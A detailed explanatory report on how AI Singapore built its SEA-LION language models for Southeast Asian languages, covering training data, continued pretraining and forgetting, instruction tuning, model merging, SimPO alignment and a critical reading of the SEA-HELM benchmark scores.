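# SEA-LION versions 2 to 4: how AI Singapore adapts open language models to Southeast Asian languages

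## From a model trained from scratch to a series of adapted models

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of open language models for the languages of Southeast Asia. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a text is likely to continue. It is open if its developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training, so that others can run the model or train it further. SEA-LION's developer, AI Singapore, is a national programme at the National University of Singapore with funding from the country's National Research Foundation. AI Singapore says on the project's GitHub page, *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*, that it aims to serve under-represented population groups and low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from.

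SEA-LION's funding comes through a two-year, S$70 million (about US$52 million) initiative that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched in 2023 with AI Singapore and the research agency A\*STAR, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. The initiative supports two national models, SEA-LION and MERaLiON, A\*STAR's model for speech and text, so the sum is not SEA-LION's budget alone. Leslie Teo, senior director for AI products at AI Singapore, told journalists in April 2024 that most of the money would go to things other than computing time (Mah, 2024, *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically*). The government's stated ambition is also modest. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How described SEA-LION as "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards"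 but a model grounded in the region.

### Tokens, training and tests

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A fixed component called the tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. AI Singapore made its first tokenizer with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new token, until the list of tokens (the vocabulary) reaches the chosen size. The Malay word *makan*, "to eat", may soon become one token if the sample contains a lot of Malay, but may stay in two or three pieces if the sample is nearly all English. A Thai or Tamil word may then stay in many more. When words are split into more tokens, the model needs more steps for the same sentence and can read less text at once.

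Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The weights start as random numbers. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely, repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Continued pretraining repeats this process on new text, but starts with the weights of a finished model. When that model comes from another organisation, it is the base model of the new one. The known danger is catastrophic forgetting, which means that the model can lose abilities it had before as its weights change to fit the new text.

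After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning trains it to follow them, using examples that pair a request with a good answer. AI Singapore often calls this supervised fine-tuning, another common name for it. It is part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining.

AI Singapore measures the results with its own test suite, SEA-HELM (Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the model card (data sheet) for a 2026 version, lists tasks that include question answering, recognising sentiment and toxic language, translation to and from English, summarising, and reasoning about causes, along with diagnostic tests of linguistic and cultural knowledge. One part, SEA-IFEval, sets constraints that a program can check, such as a particular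 first word or number of sections. An answer in the wrong language fails even if it meets these constraints. In SEA-MTBench, an outside model judges the tested model's two-turn conversations against those of a reference model. The question-answering tasks cover seven languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

AI Singapore therefore designs the benchmark that is used to test its own models, as well as those of other developers. Its documents from 2024 still refer to BHASA, a benchmark suite that researchers mainly from the National University of Singapore published in 2023. They developed it independently of the work on SEA-LION, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*.

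### Version 1

The edit history of AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* (2023) shows that staff were editing the first model card on 31 October 2023. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* dates the launch to November. The model came in two sizes, with three and seven billion parameters (individual weights), usually written 3B and 7B.

AI Singapore decided against building on Meta's Llama 2, which was already available, because Teo wanted a model that people could use without copyright risk and Meta had not disclosed Llama 2's training data. Computer Weekly also reports Teo's estimate that Southeast Asian content made up 0.5% of that data, compared with 13% of SEA-LION's.

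The figures in AI Singapore's *sea-lion-7b* confirm the 13%. The training data came to 980 billion tokens, of which about 128 billion were in nine regional languages (the seven of SEA-HELM plus Khmer and Lao). Half of those were Vietnamese. English web text made up 58% of the total and Chinese 9%, and most of the rest was program code. The team ran short of text in the smaller languages, so it repeated what it had. For example, it found 0.27 billion tokens of Lao and trained the model on them four times, which brought Lao to 0.12% of the training data.

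AI Singapore trained its own tokenizer on 20 million lines sampled from the training data and gave it a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, eight times the size of Llama 2's. Training the 7B model took 22 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the model card. Computer Weekly reported 26 days for the 7B model and 14 days for the 3B model.

The resulting model was weak in general but had some regional strengths. On MMLU, an English exam with four options per question, the 7B model scored 26.87%, barely above guessing. AI Singapore then tuned it on thousands of English and Indonesian instruction pairs, with a smaller pool in other languages, and released the result on 31 January 2024. NVIDIA's *sea-lion-7b-instruct* reproduces the Indonesian test results, which count only answers in the right language. The tuned model scored 91.45 on sentiment, above GPT-4's 74.14, and 68.41 on question answering,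 where Llama 2 7B Chat scored 11.12. On causal reasoning it scored 60.80, well below GPT-4's 96.00 and the 82.00 scored by the second edition of SeaLLM, Alibaba's regional model of the same size.

### Version 2 and what it saved

In April 2024, the plan was to build larger models. Teo told Mah that a SEA-LION model with about 13 billion parameters could appear by the middle of the year and one with 30 billion at the end of the year. AI Singapore's list of releases includes neither. Instead, on 30 July 2024, the team released the weights of version 2, which was adapted from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct.

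AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B* describes continued pretraining on about 48 billion tokens in English, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The model kept Llama 3's tokenizer instead of using a custom one, and Meta's Llama 3 licence replaced the MIT licence of version 1. AI Singapore's *Llama-SEA-LION-v2-8B-IT* reports that the model was then instruction-tuned on around 100,000 English pairs and around 50,000 pairs in regional languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. Version 2.1 was an update aimed at conversation. AI Singapore says it gives more helpful and more fitting replies in the regional languages, and its list of releases shows no separate round of continued pretraining for this version.

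Adding up the sources in the two model cards shows how differently the team spent its tokens.

| | Version 1 (7B) | Version 2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| English, code and technical text | 762 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
| Chinese | 91 billion | none |
| Vietnamese | 63.4 billion | 8 billion |
| Thai | 21.6 billion | 8 billion |
| Indonesian | 14.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Tamil | 10.2 billion | 8 billion |
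| Filipino, Burmese, Khmer, Malay, Lao | 18 billion | none |
| Total, as stated | 980 billion | 48 billion |
| Chips and time | 256 A100s, 22 days | 64 H100s, 2 days |

The total number of training tokens fell to about a twentieth. Regional text fell only to a quarter, from 128 to 32 billion tokens, so its share of the mix rose from 13% to two thirds. The amount of Tamil text hardly shrank. Most of the reduction was in English and code, which Meta had already trained Llama 3 on.

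Training version 1 took about 135,000 chip-hours (256 chips × 22 days × 24 hours), and training version 2 took about 3,100 (64 chips × 2 days × 24 hours). This ratio of 44 to 1 overstates the difference in computation, because version 2 used the H100, a faster chip. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.1 × 10²² operations for version 1 and about 2.3 × 10²¹ for version 2, a factor of 18.

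The token counts are not quite comparable either, because AI Singapore counted version 2's tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer, and a tokenizer that splits Tamil into smaller pieces produces more tokens from the same text. Part of the saving also came from dropping five of the nine regional languages.

### The reasons for the change

AI Singapore's fullest explanation came well over a year later. SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai banking group, summarised a talk by Teo on 21 December 2025 in *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products*. According to the summary, the team trained version 1 from scratch to prove that local data make a difference, then switched to continued pretraining of the best open models because this cuts costs and reduces catastrophic forgetting.

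The figures above make the point about cost easy to accept. The point about forgetting is puzzling, because a model trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to lose, so the problem arises only when a team starts from an already trained model. Teo may have been comparing continued pretraining with other ways of adapting a model, but the wording is SCB 10X's, and the intended comparison is unclear from it.

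The other reason on record for the switch is better open models. IMDA's programme page (version of 8 January 2026) describes SEA-LION as building on leading open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen and "inheriting their strengths". Mark Pereira, head of partnerships for AI products at AI Singapore, made a similar case to Thian in early 2026, in *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Pereira wanted SEA-LION to "find its own place within the AI architecture", which Thian glosses as not having to reinvent the wheel. Tan's speech of 28 November 2025 gives no reason for the switch.

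Speed may have been a motive for adapting existing models, but this is an inference, since none of these speakers mentions it as one. Training for two days instead of 22 lets a small team (Teo put it at 20 people in 2024) follow each new generation of open models, and the later releases fit that pattern.

The copyright argument, which had ruled out Llama 2, does not appear in any of these explanations. In April 2024 Teo was still defending cautious data sourcing, while conceding that as a result "our models will not be as good". Three months later AI Singapore adopted weights that Meta had trained on data Meta had chosen.

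### The releases

Many of the models have two dates because AI Singapore posted the weights before anyone announced them. The gap was longest for the model based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The hosting company Featherless AI dates the weights to 16 October 2025 in *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, and Alibaba Cloud announced the model on 24 November in *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). For version 4 based on Google's Gemma 3 27B, Featherless AI's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025) gives 11 August, while AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT-NVFP4* (2025), which covers a compressed version, is dated 25 August. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* dates the same release to "late 2025", which is too late to match either date. AI Singapore posted the weights for version 4.5 on 14 May 2026, according to Featherless AI's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*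 (2026), and Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced the model on 20 May.

The remaining posting dates, from version 3 to the Apertus model, come from Featherless AI's pages for *Gemma-SEA-LION-v3-9B* (2024), *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B* (2024), *Llama-SEA-LION-v3.5-70B-R* (2025), *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* (2025) and *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* (2026). The month and sizes for version 4.8 come from LLM Reference's model directory, *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, not from AI Singapore itself.

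In the table, "the seven" are the SEA-HELM languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. A dash marks a detail missing from both AI Singapore's list of releases and the directory.

| Version | Base model | Size | Date | Languages named | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3B, 7B | November 2023 | 11: the seven, English, Chinese, Khmer, Lao | no; from scratch, 980 billion tokens |
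| 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8B | weights 30 July 2024 | 5: English, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | yes, 48 billion |
| 3 | Gemma 2 9B | 9B | weights 30 October 2024 | 13: the seven, English, Chinese, Khmer, Lao, Javanese, Sundanese | yes, 200 billion |
| 3 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 8B, 70B | late 2024 (8B weights 11 December) | 11: as version 1 | yes, 200 billion for the 8B |
| 3.5 | Llama 3.1, through version 3 | 8B, 70B | April 2025 (70B weights 13 April) | 13: as version 3 on Gemma | no new round |
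| 4 | Gemma 3 27B | 27B | weights 11 August 2025 | 11: as version 1 | yes, 500 billion |
| 4 | Qwen3-32B | 32B | weights 16 October 2025, announced 24 November | the seven and English | yes, 100 billion (disputed) |
| 4 | Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B | 8B weights 21 November 2025, card 1 December | the seven and English | no |
| 4 | Apertus 8B | 8B | weights 5 February 2026 | the seven and English | no |
| 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 4B | by early 2026 | – | no |
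| 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B; Gemma 4 E2B | 27B; 2B effective | weights 14 May 2026 (27B), announced 20 May | the seven and English (27B) | no |
| 4.8 | Nemotron 3 | 30B, 120B | September 2026 | – | – |

Two of AI Singapore's own documents conflict on the disputed entry. Its GitHub page lists the Qwen3-32B model as fine-tuned only, whereas the model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025), describes continued pretraining on about 100 billion tokens. The table follows the model card because it is more specific and even names the text collection. Either way, continued pretraining grew from 48 to 500 billion tokens in a year, and AI Singapore then dropped it from the models that followed. For version 4.5, AI Singapore used only distillation, in which a model learns to match a stronger one, and merging, which combines the weights of several models.

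The lists of supported languages changed in a similar way. AI Singapore named 13 languages for *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*, the first version 3 model, though its GitHub page of 1 November 2024 counted Javanese and Sundanese as "dialects" (AI Singapore, 2024). *Llama-SEA-LION-v3.5-8B-R* (AI Singapore, 2025) lists the same 13, which is odd because *Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B*, the card for the model it is built on, lists 11 and shows no Javanese or Sundanese in the training data. From the Qwen models of late 2025 on, the cards list English and the seven Southeast Asian languages.

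Excluding English and Chinese, which are among the 13, the number of regional languages fell from eleven to seven, with Khmer, Lao, Javanese and Sundanese dropped. The remaining seven are the same ones covered by SEA-HELM's question-answering tasks. AI Singapore has not explained whether it chose the languages to match the tests or whether a shortage of good data limited both. A newer model may still handle Khmer or Lao, since Qwen3 supports over 100 languages before AI Singapore adapts it, but question-answering scores in the seven tested languages cannot confirm that. On its January 2026 page, IMDA still credits SEA-LION with performing well in "over 13" languages of the region. Pereira told Thian that, for the languages with the least text, the team now looks to local partners in industry and government to build "offspring models".

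## How version 3 was trained and what each step added

Version 3 is the best-documented SEA-LION release because the team tested the model after every stage of training. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues published the scores in *SEA-LION* in April 2025 and presented the work at a conference in Mumbai that December. They adapted two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B, in much the same way. Both models and those they were compared with date from 2024, so the scores show how small models from that year performed.

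### The data and the schedule

The team first chose the mix of training text by running trials of 10 billion tokens each with different proportions. They settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code, which comes to 110, 50 and 40 billion tokens in the full run of 200 billion. The Southeast Asian text teaches the model new languages, while the English and code help preserve what it already knows. Ng and colleagues do not report the trials' scores.

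The 110 billion "Southeast Asian" tokens include 26 billion in Chinese. AI Singapore's breakdown for the Llama model lists 26 billion each for Vietnamese and Indonesian and 20 billion for Thai. Filipino, Malay and Tamil share 6 billion, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese share another 6 billion. Version 2 had 8 billion tokens of Tamil alone. AI Singapore's more detailed breakdown for the Gemma model lists about 1 billion tokens of Tamil and 0.4 billion of Lao, even though the team used its encyclopaedia and news text in these languages four times.

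During training, the tokenizer randomly skipped some of its usual joins, a technique called BPE-dropout. The word *makan* might therefore appear whole in one place and in pieces in another, which makes the model less dependent on one way of splitting a word.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate helps the model learn new text quickly but overwrites more of what it learned before. The team raised the rate gradually over the first 10% of the run, held it at 0.00001 for the next 80%, and lowered it to a hundredth of that over the last 10%.

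Each run used eight machines with eight chips each. The Llama model took about six days and the Gemma model about ten. AI Singapore's model card for the Llama model gives 136 hours on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, or about 8,700 chip-hours, nearly three times as many as version 2 needed. The Gemma run took about 15,400 chip-hours on H100s, not counting a ninth machine listed on its model card. All the later steps together took only 1,024 chip-hours for Llama and about 1,350 for Gemma.

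### What continued pretraining added

Ng and colleagues say continued pretraining raised the SEA-HELM average by 6.05 points for Llama and 7.19 for Gemma. Both figures match their tables, but they measure gains over Meta's and Google's plain models, which had no instruction tuning. That is the right comparison for Gemma, since AI Singapore's model card confirms that training began from the plain model. The Llama run began from the Instruct model, which scored 41.48. After 200 billion tokens the score was 41.42, so continued pretraining did not raise Llama's average.

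That comparison is not fair either. According to the model cards, AI Singapore tested the continued-pretraining models "five-shot", with five solved examples in each prompt, and the instruction-tuned models "zero-shot", with none. Examples help a lot when the test accepts answers only in a strict format. Meta's plain Llama scored 38.88 on the Tamil tasks and its Instruct version only 15.40, but instruction tuning is unlikely to have destroyed more than half of the model's Tamil ability. The 7.19-point gain for Gemma is therefore the more trustworthy estimate, and the gain for Llama is unknown.

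The team also saw a large improvement in following instructions, which it attributes to having started "from the instruct models". That cannot explain Gemma's improvement, because Gemma started from the plain model and still rose from 4.76 to 25.71 on the Indonesian version of the test. A more likely cause is the training text, since the English part of the Gemma mix included 5 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions.

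### What it erased

The damage is clearest on IFEval, the English original of the instruction-following test in SEA-HELM. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 77.03 before continued pretraining and 16.56 after it. Meta's base model, which has no instruction tuning, scored 12.70, so continued pretraining removed nearly all the benefit of Meta's instruction tuning on this test. The score for competition mathematics also fell, from 17.45 to 9.89. General knowledge declined much less, from 29.36 to 27.60 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam.

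This is catastrophic forgetting. Continued pretraining doesn't reward the model for answering requests, so its weights drift away from the values that made it do so. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes data like the original training data into the new data. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that replaying as little as 1 to 5% of the original data can help. AI Singapore's 25% share of English data is far higher, and Ng and colleagues credit it with limiting the forgetting. It may well have protected the model's knowledge of English, but it consisted mostly of ordinary documents, which do little to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

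Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern in a controlled test at Samsung Research. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct further on news articles. The share of IFEval prompts for which it met every constraint fell from 35.30% to 29.21% after 100 million tokens and to 22.55% after a billion, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose slightly. They advise against any continued pretraining of instruction-tuned models. AI Singapore did this with Llama on 200 times as much text, and then had to restore the model's ability to follow instructions.

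The old ability may not be entirely gone. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) attributes most forgetting during later tuning to a suppressed ability to follow instructions, while the knowledge largely remains. If that holds here, the old ability should be easy to restore, and the next steps suggest that it was.

### Two rounds of instruction tuning

The first round used about 9.5 million instruction pairs, mostly in English and mostly about reasoning, mathematics and code. It brought the Llama model's English IFEval score back up from 16.56 to 62.89, a gain of 46.33 points. Ng and colleagues report a gain of only 3.86 points for Llama and 9.72 for Gemma, but their tables imply 26.75 for Gemma. The reported figures are the gaps between the plain models and the models after continued pretraining, so they seem to have been put in the wrong paragraph.

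The second round used about 7.3 million pairs. Two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5-32B, generated 5 million of them in Southeast Asian languages, and the rest were in English. AI Singapore's *Llama3.1 8B CPT SEA-LIONv3 Instruct* divides the same overall total of 16.8 million pairs slightly differently, into 12.3 million in English and 4.5 million in regional languages. By either count, most of the regional instruction data came from other companies' models, and a smaller share came from native speakers.

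This round added 8.73 points to the Llama model's SEA-HELM average and 10.10 to Gemma's. Tamil gained most, with the Llama model's score rising from 27.53 to 44.80. The Llama model's English did not get worse, as its IFEval score rose again to 78.78, slightly above that of Meta's original. Conversation was still weak. The Llama model averaged 50.53 over three languages in SEA-MTBench, against 56.10 for Meta's original, with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-3.5 as the reference.

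### Merging

The team turned to merging to recover what the model had lost along the way. Merging needs no training data. It works on models that share an ancestor, because their weights still correspond to one another position by position. In its simplest form, it subtracts the ancestor's weights from those of each descendant and adds the differences back together:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

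Here $\theta_0$ is the ancestor's weights, $\theta_i$ is each descendant's weights, and $w_i$ is how much each difference counts. AI Singapore used DARE TIES, Consensus TA and DELLA-Linear, which refine this method to handle differences that are redundant or conflict with each other.

Jindal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that this can restore an ability. They subtracted the weights of plain Llama 3 from those of Meta's Instruct model and added the difference to a plain model they had trained on a billion tokens of news. The merged model met every constraint in 37.52% of the IFEval prompts, compared with 35.30% for the Instruct model, and the method required no new instruction pairs. It did not restore everything, since the merged model scored 49.51% on school mathematics when answers had to follow a strict format, well below the Instruct model's 74.98%.

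AI Singapore merged the Llama model twice at this point. The first merge combined the results of the two tuning rounds with the model from continued pretraining. The second added three finished models from outside this training run: Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, SEA-LION version 2.1, and Arcee AI's SuperNova-Lite. The second merge raised the English IFEval score to 82.61 and the average conversation score to 58.19, but lowered the Tamil score from 46.63 to 35.40, probably because Meta's model was poor at the Tamil tasks and the merged model inherited this weakness.

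### Preference alignment with SimPO

The next step was meant to make the answers more helpful. Preference alignment uses a request with two answers, one marked as better, and trains the model to make the better one more likely. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures the change against a frozen copy of the model, which takes up memory. AI Singapore used SimPO, a simpler method from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, that does without the copy. For a request $x$, a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training minimises the average over all pairs of

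$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The term $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole answer. It becomes more negative with every token, so the formula divides it by the answer's length $|y|$ to get an average per token. Without this division, long answers would tend to score lower, and training would inflate their probability to compensate. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the two answers' averages, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer should score higher. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

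Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, and the averages are −1.0 for the better answer and −1.2 for the worse. The better answer already has the higher average, but the bracket is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 and the loss is 1.04, so training continues to push the averages apart. At −0.8 and −1.6, the bracket is +0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44.

Meng and colleagues had good results with Gemma 2, one of the same model families. The win rate of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. The drawback, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, is that without a frozen copy nothing ties the model to its earlier behaviour, so it has more freedom to drift.

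The Llama model did drift, with Tamil dropping again, to 26.40, and Thai instruction-following falling from 78 to 68, while its conversation average rose from 58.19 to 65.93. Ng and colleagues put conversation first at this stage and accepted the losses. They also note that the aligned model writes longer answers, which judge models tend to favour, but they mention no correction for length in SEA-MTBench. The alignment did not cover safety, and AI Singapore warns on the model card that users must do their own safety tuning.

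A final merge combined the aligned model with the version from before alignment and, once more, Meta's original. The result kept almost all of the gain in conversation and brought the Tamil score back up to 43.61, higher than any of the three models merged (15.40, 35.40 and 26.40). Ng and colleagues don't explain this beyond saying that they chose the models by trial.

The table shows the Llama model's scores at every step. The first column is the average Ng and colleagues published. The second is the plain mean of the ten SEA-HELM scores they list for each model, of which four cover language tasks, three cover following instructions and three cover conversation. An asterisk marks five-shot results.

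| Llama model after | Published average | Mean of the ten scores | Tamil tasks | Conversation | English IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41.48 | 54.72 | 15.40 | 56.10 | 77.03 |
| Continued pretraining | 41.42* | – | 43.03* | – | 16.56 |
| Instruction tuning, round 1 | 50.76 | 51.49 | 27.53 | 45.20 | 62.89 |
| Instruction tuning, round 2 | 59.49 | 57.67 | 44.80 | 50.53 | 78.78 |
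| First merge | 59.36 | 60.50 | 46.63 | 53.78 | 76.16 |
| Second merge | 58.01 | 62.02 | 35.40 | 58.19 | 82.61 |
| SimPO | 51.30 | 60.84 | 26.40 | 65.93 | 75.76 |
| Final merge | 61.84 | 66.41 | 43.61 | 65.37 | 80.35 |

### The Gemma model

The Gemma model went through the same two rounds of instruction tuning but only two merges. The first merge combined the tuned model with Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. After SimPO training, the second merge added FuseChat, another tuned version of Gemma.

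| Gemma model after | Published average | Mean of the ten scores | Conversation | English IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: plain Gemma 2 9B | 41.48* | – | – | 20.40 |
| Continued pretraining | 48.67* | – | – | 30.12 |
| Instruction tuning, round 1 | 56.56 | 55.59 | 49.89 | 56.87 |
| Instruction tuning, round 2 | 66.66 | 66.72 | 59.41 | 83.00 |
| First merge | 69.26 | 71.02 | 65.31 | 82.09 |
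| SimPO | 69.37 | 71.74 | 72.02 | 80.23 |
| Final merge | 69.35 | 71.83 | 69.40 | 81.85 |
| For comparison: Google's Gemma 2 9B IT | 55.33 | 68.17 | 70.22 | 74.36 |

SimPO harmed this model much less than it harmed Llama, so the method does not inevitably cause such losses. The final merge did not raise the average score and reversed some of the gain in conversation. The finished model scored lower than Google's in Indonesian conversation (65.85 against 68.78) and Thai conversation (69.07 against 73.51), and higher only in Vietnamese (73.27 against 68.37). These scores give little reason to prefer the SEA-LION version for an Indonesian or Thai chatbot.

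### How large the gains really are

The whole process raised the published average by 20.36 points for Llama and, compared with Google's tuned model, by 14.02 for Gemma. But these averages are inconsistent with the individual scores published beside them. Google's tuned Gemma has a lower average than AI Singapore's Gemma after its first round of tuning, 55.33 against 56.56, even though it does better on all ten scores. No fixed weighting of the ten scores can produce that. The Llama results contain a smaller contradiction, as the average fell after the first merge although nine scores rose and the tenth did not change. Ng and colleagues mention leaving out the conversation scores, but both contradictions remain without them.

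The plain means give smaller gains, 11.7 points for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Without conversation, the gains are 12.7 and 5.6. Nearly a quarter of Llama's improvement comes from the Tamil tasks, where Meta's model had started so low. The order of the models also changes. The finished Llama model leads Google's Gemma 61.84 to 55.33 in the published averages, but Google's model, which had no regional training by AI Singapore, has the higher result on seven of the ten scores. The claim to have overtaken the other regional models is better supported, since the finished Llama model also clearly leads Sailor2 and SeaLLMs v3 in the plain means.

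Many of the differences between steps are also too small to mean much. The Indonesian and Vietnamese instruction-following scores are all multiples of 1/105, so each test probably has 105 prompts. With so few prompts, a score of around 80 has a standard error of about four points.

The English results need a similar correction. The Gemma model averaged 35.43 on six English tests, 6.57 points above the 28.86 of Google's version. About four of those points come from competition mathematics, where Google's model scored 0.23, although the plain Gemma had scored 13.14. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero on the same test, although its plain version scored 18.88. The scoring program probably failed to recognise how Google's model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write their answers.

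Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same score as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares models question by question. In its tests, instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the worst losses in culture and knowledge, and merging did not reliably prevent forgetting. SEA-LION is supposed to add knowledge of Southeast Asian culture, but AI Singapore's tables contain only totals, so they don't show which facts about the region the model gained or lost during training.

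When the team ran its tests, SEA-HELM covered only Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and Tamil had no test of conversation or of following instructions. Burmese, Chinese, Filipino, Khmer, Lao and Malay have no scores, which Ng and colleagues attribute to a lack of proper benchmarks. The team had very little text for any of these six except Chinese, so it is still unknown whether 0.4 billion tokens of Lao, for example, was enough to make a difference.

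## The reasoning models and the version 4 family

### Version 3.5 and the thinking switch

For version 3.5, AI Singapore changed only the post-training and did no more continued pretraining. This produced two "hybrid" models, 8B-R and 70B-R, which can answer directly or write out intermediate reasoning first (thinking mode).

AI Singapore tuned the 8B model from the version 3 checkpoint saved after continued pretraining, so it skipped the instruction tuning, merging and preference alignment that had repaired version 3. The 70B model started from the finished instruction-tuned version. The new instruction tuning for both models was in English and regional languages "such as" Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, a much shorter list than the 13 languages the models are supposed to support.

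The chat template, a small script that comes with the tokenizer, switches between the modes. It turns a conversation into one continuous text for the model, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends. By default, thinking is set to "on", and the model reasons before it answers. If the user sets it to "off", the template produces a slightly different text and the model answers straight away. The same weights work for both modes because the model learned in training to respond to the difference in the text.

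The 8B model's card does not identify any reasoning data or any other model that supplied it. It also gives no scores with thinking on and off, so it offers no evidence that the reasoning improves answers in languages such as Tamil.

The 70B model's template opens with a start-of-text marker in the style of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the model stops at the matching end marker, whereas the 8B model stops at Llama's own. In January 2025 DeepSeek had released a 70B Llama model trained on the answers of its reasoning model R1. AI Singapore may have merged that model into its own, trained from it or only borrowed its template. The model's description mentions none of these possibilities, and the markers alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

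### Version 4 on Gemma 3

For the first version 4 model, AI Singapore returned to continued pretraining, on a larger scale than before. It trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on about 500 billion tokens, sampled from a pool of over a trillion, according to AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* (2025). By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 8.1 × 10²² operations, twice as many as training version 1 from scratch. AI Singapore had started adapting existing models to save computing power, but now it used a comparable amount to get a much better model.

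Google provided the computing clusters and helped with the training methods. Google DeepMind reports in *SEA-LION v4 is an open multimodal model trained for Southeast Asian languages* that its version of Nvidia's NeMo training software processed 13 to 23% more text in a given time than Composer, another training tool. Further work on the set-up for Gemma 3 nearly halved the time per training step. Both figures come from the company that supplied the software. The team tested its ideas on Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters before training the large one.

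The team sorted its training text into quality tiers and used more of the better text, such as research papers, and less of the worse, such as casual forum posts. This improved the model's performance in Indonesian and Tagalog without harming it in other languages. The experiments also suggested that Gemma 3 had already been trained on most of the good public text in the larger languages. For Indonesian, text that was new to the model worked better than text it had probably been trained on before. A team adapting a recent model therefore gains less from collecting public web text again, and has to find or create text that the base model's developer didn't have.

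Post-training used about 10 million question-answer pairs, according to AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-IT* (2025). Good instruction data are scarce in the regional languages, so the team generated many of the pairs from documents it had collected for continued pretraining. An automated process checked whether a document could support a conversation, then outlined the conversation, wrote it and reviewed the result.

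For preference alignment, the team had good answers rewritten to be worse. It then applied direct preference optimization, the method that SimPO had replaced in version 3, and reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Deliberately worsened answers are easy to produce, but their faults may differ from those in the model's own answers.

The model also inherits Gemma 3's ability to take images as input and its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, of 128,000 tokens. AI Singapore later trained a separate vision version on about 540,000 pairs of instructions and images (*Model Card for Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B-VL*, 2025).

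### Version 4 on Qwen3, and models for laptops

The version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a fifth as much continued pretraining, about 100 billion tokens if the model card is right, and was then trained on about 8 million instruction pairs. Alibaba provided technical support for the post-training, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025).

Qwen3 already had a thinking mode, so AI Singapore didn't have to create one. It turned thinking off by default, whereas version 3.5 had it on by default. Qwen3's template turns thinking off by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.

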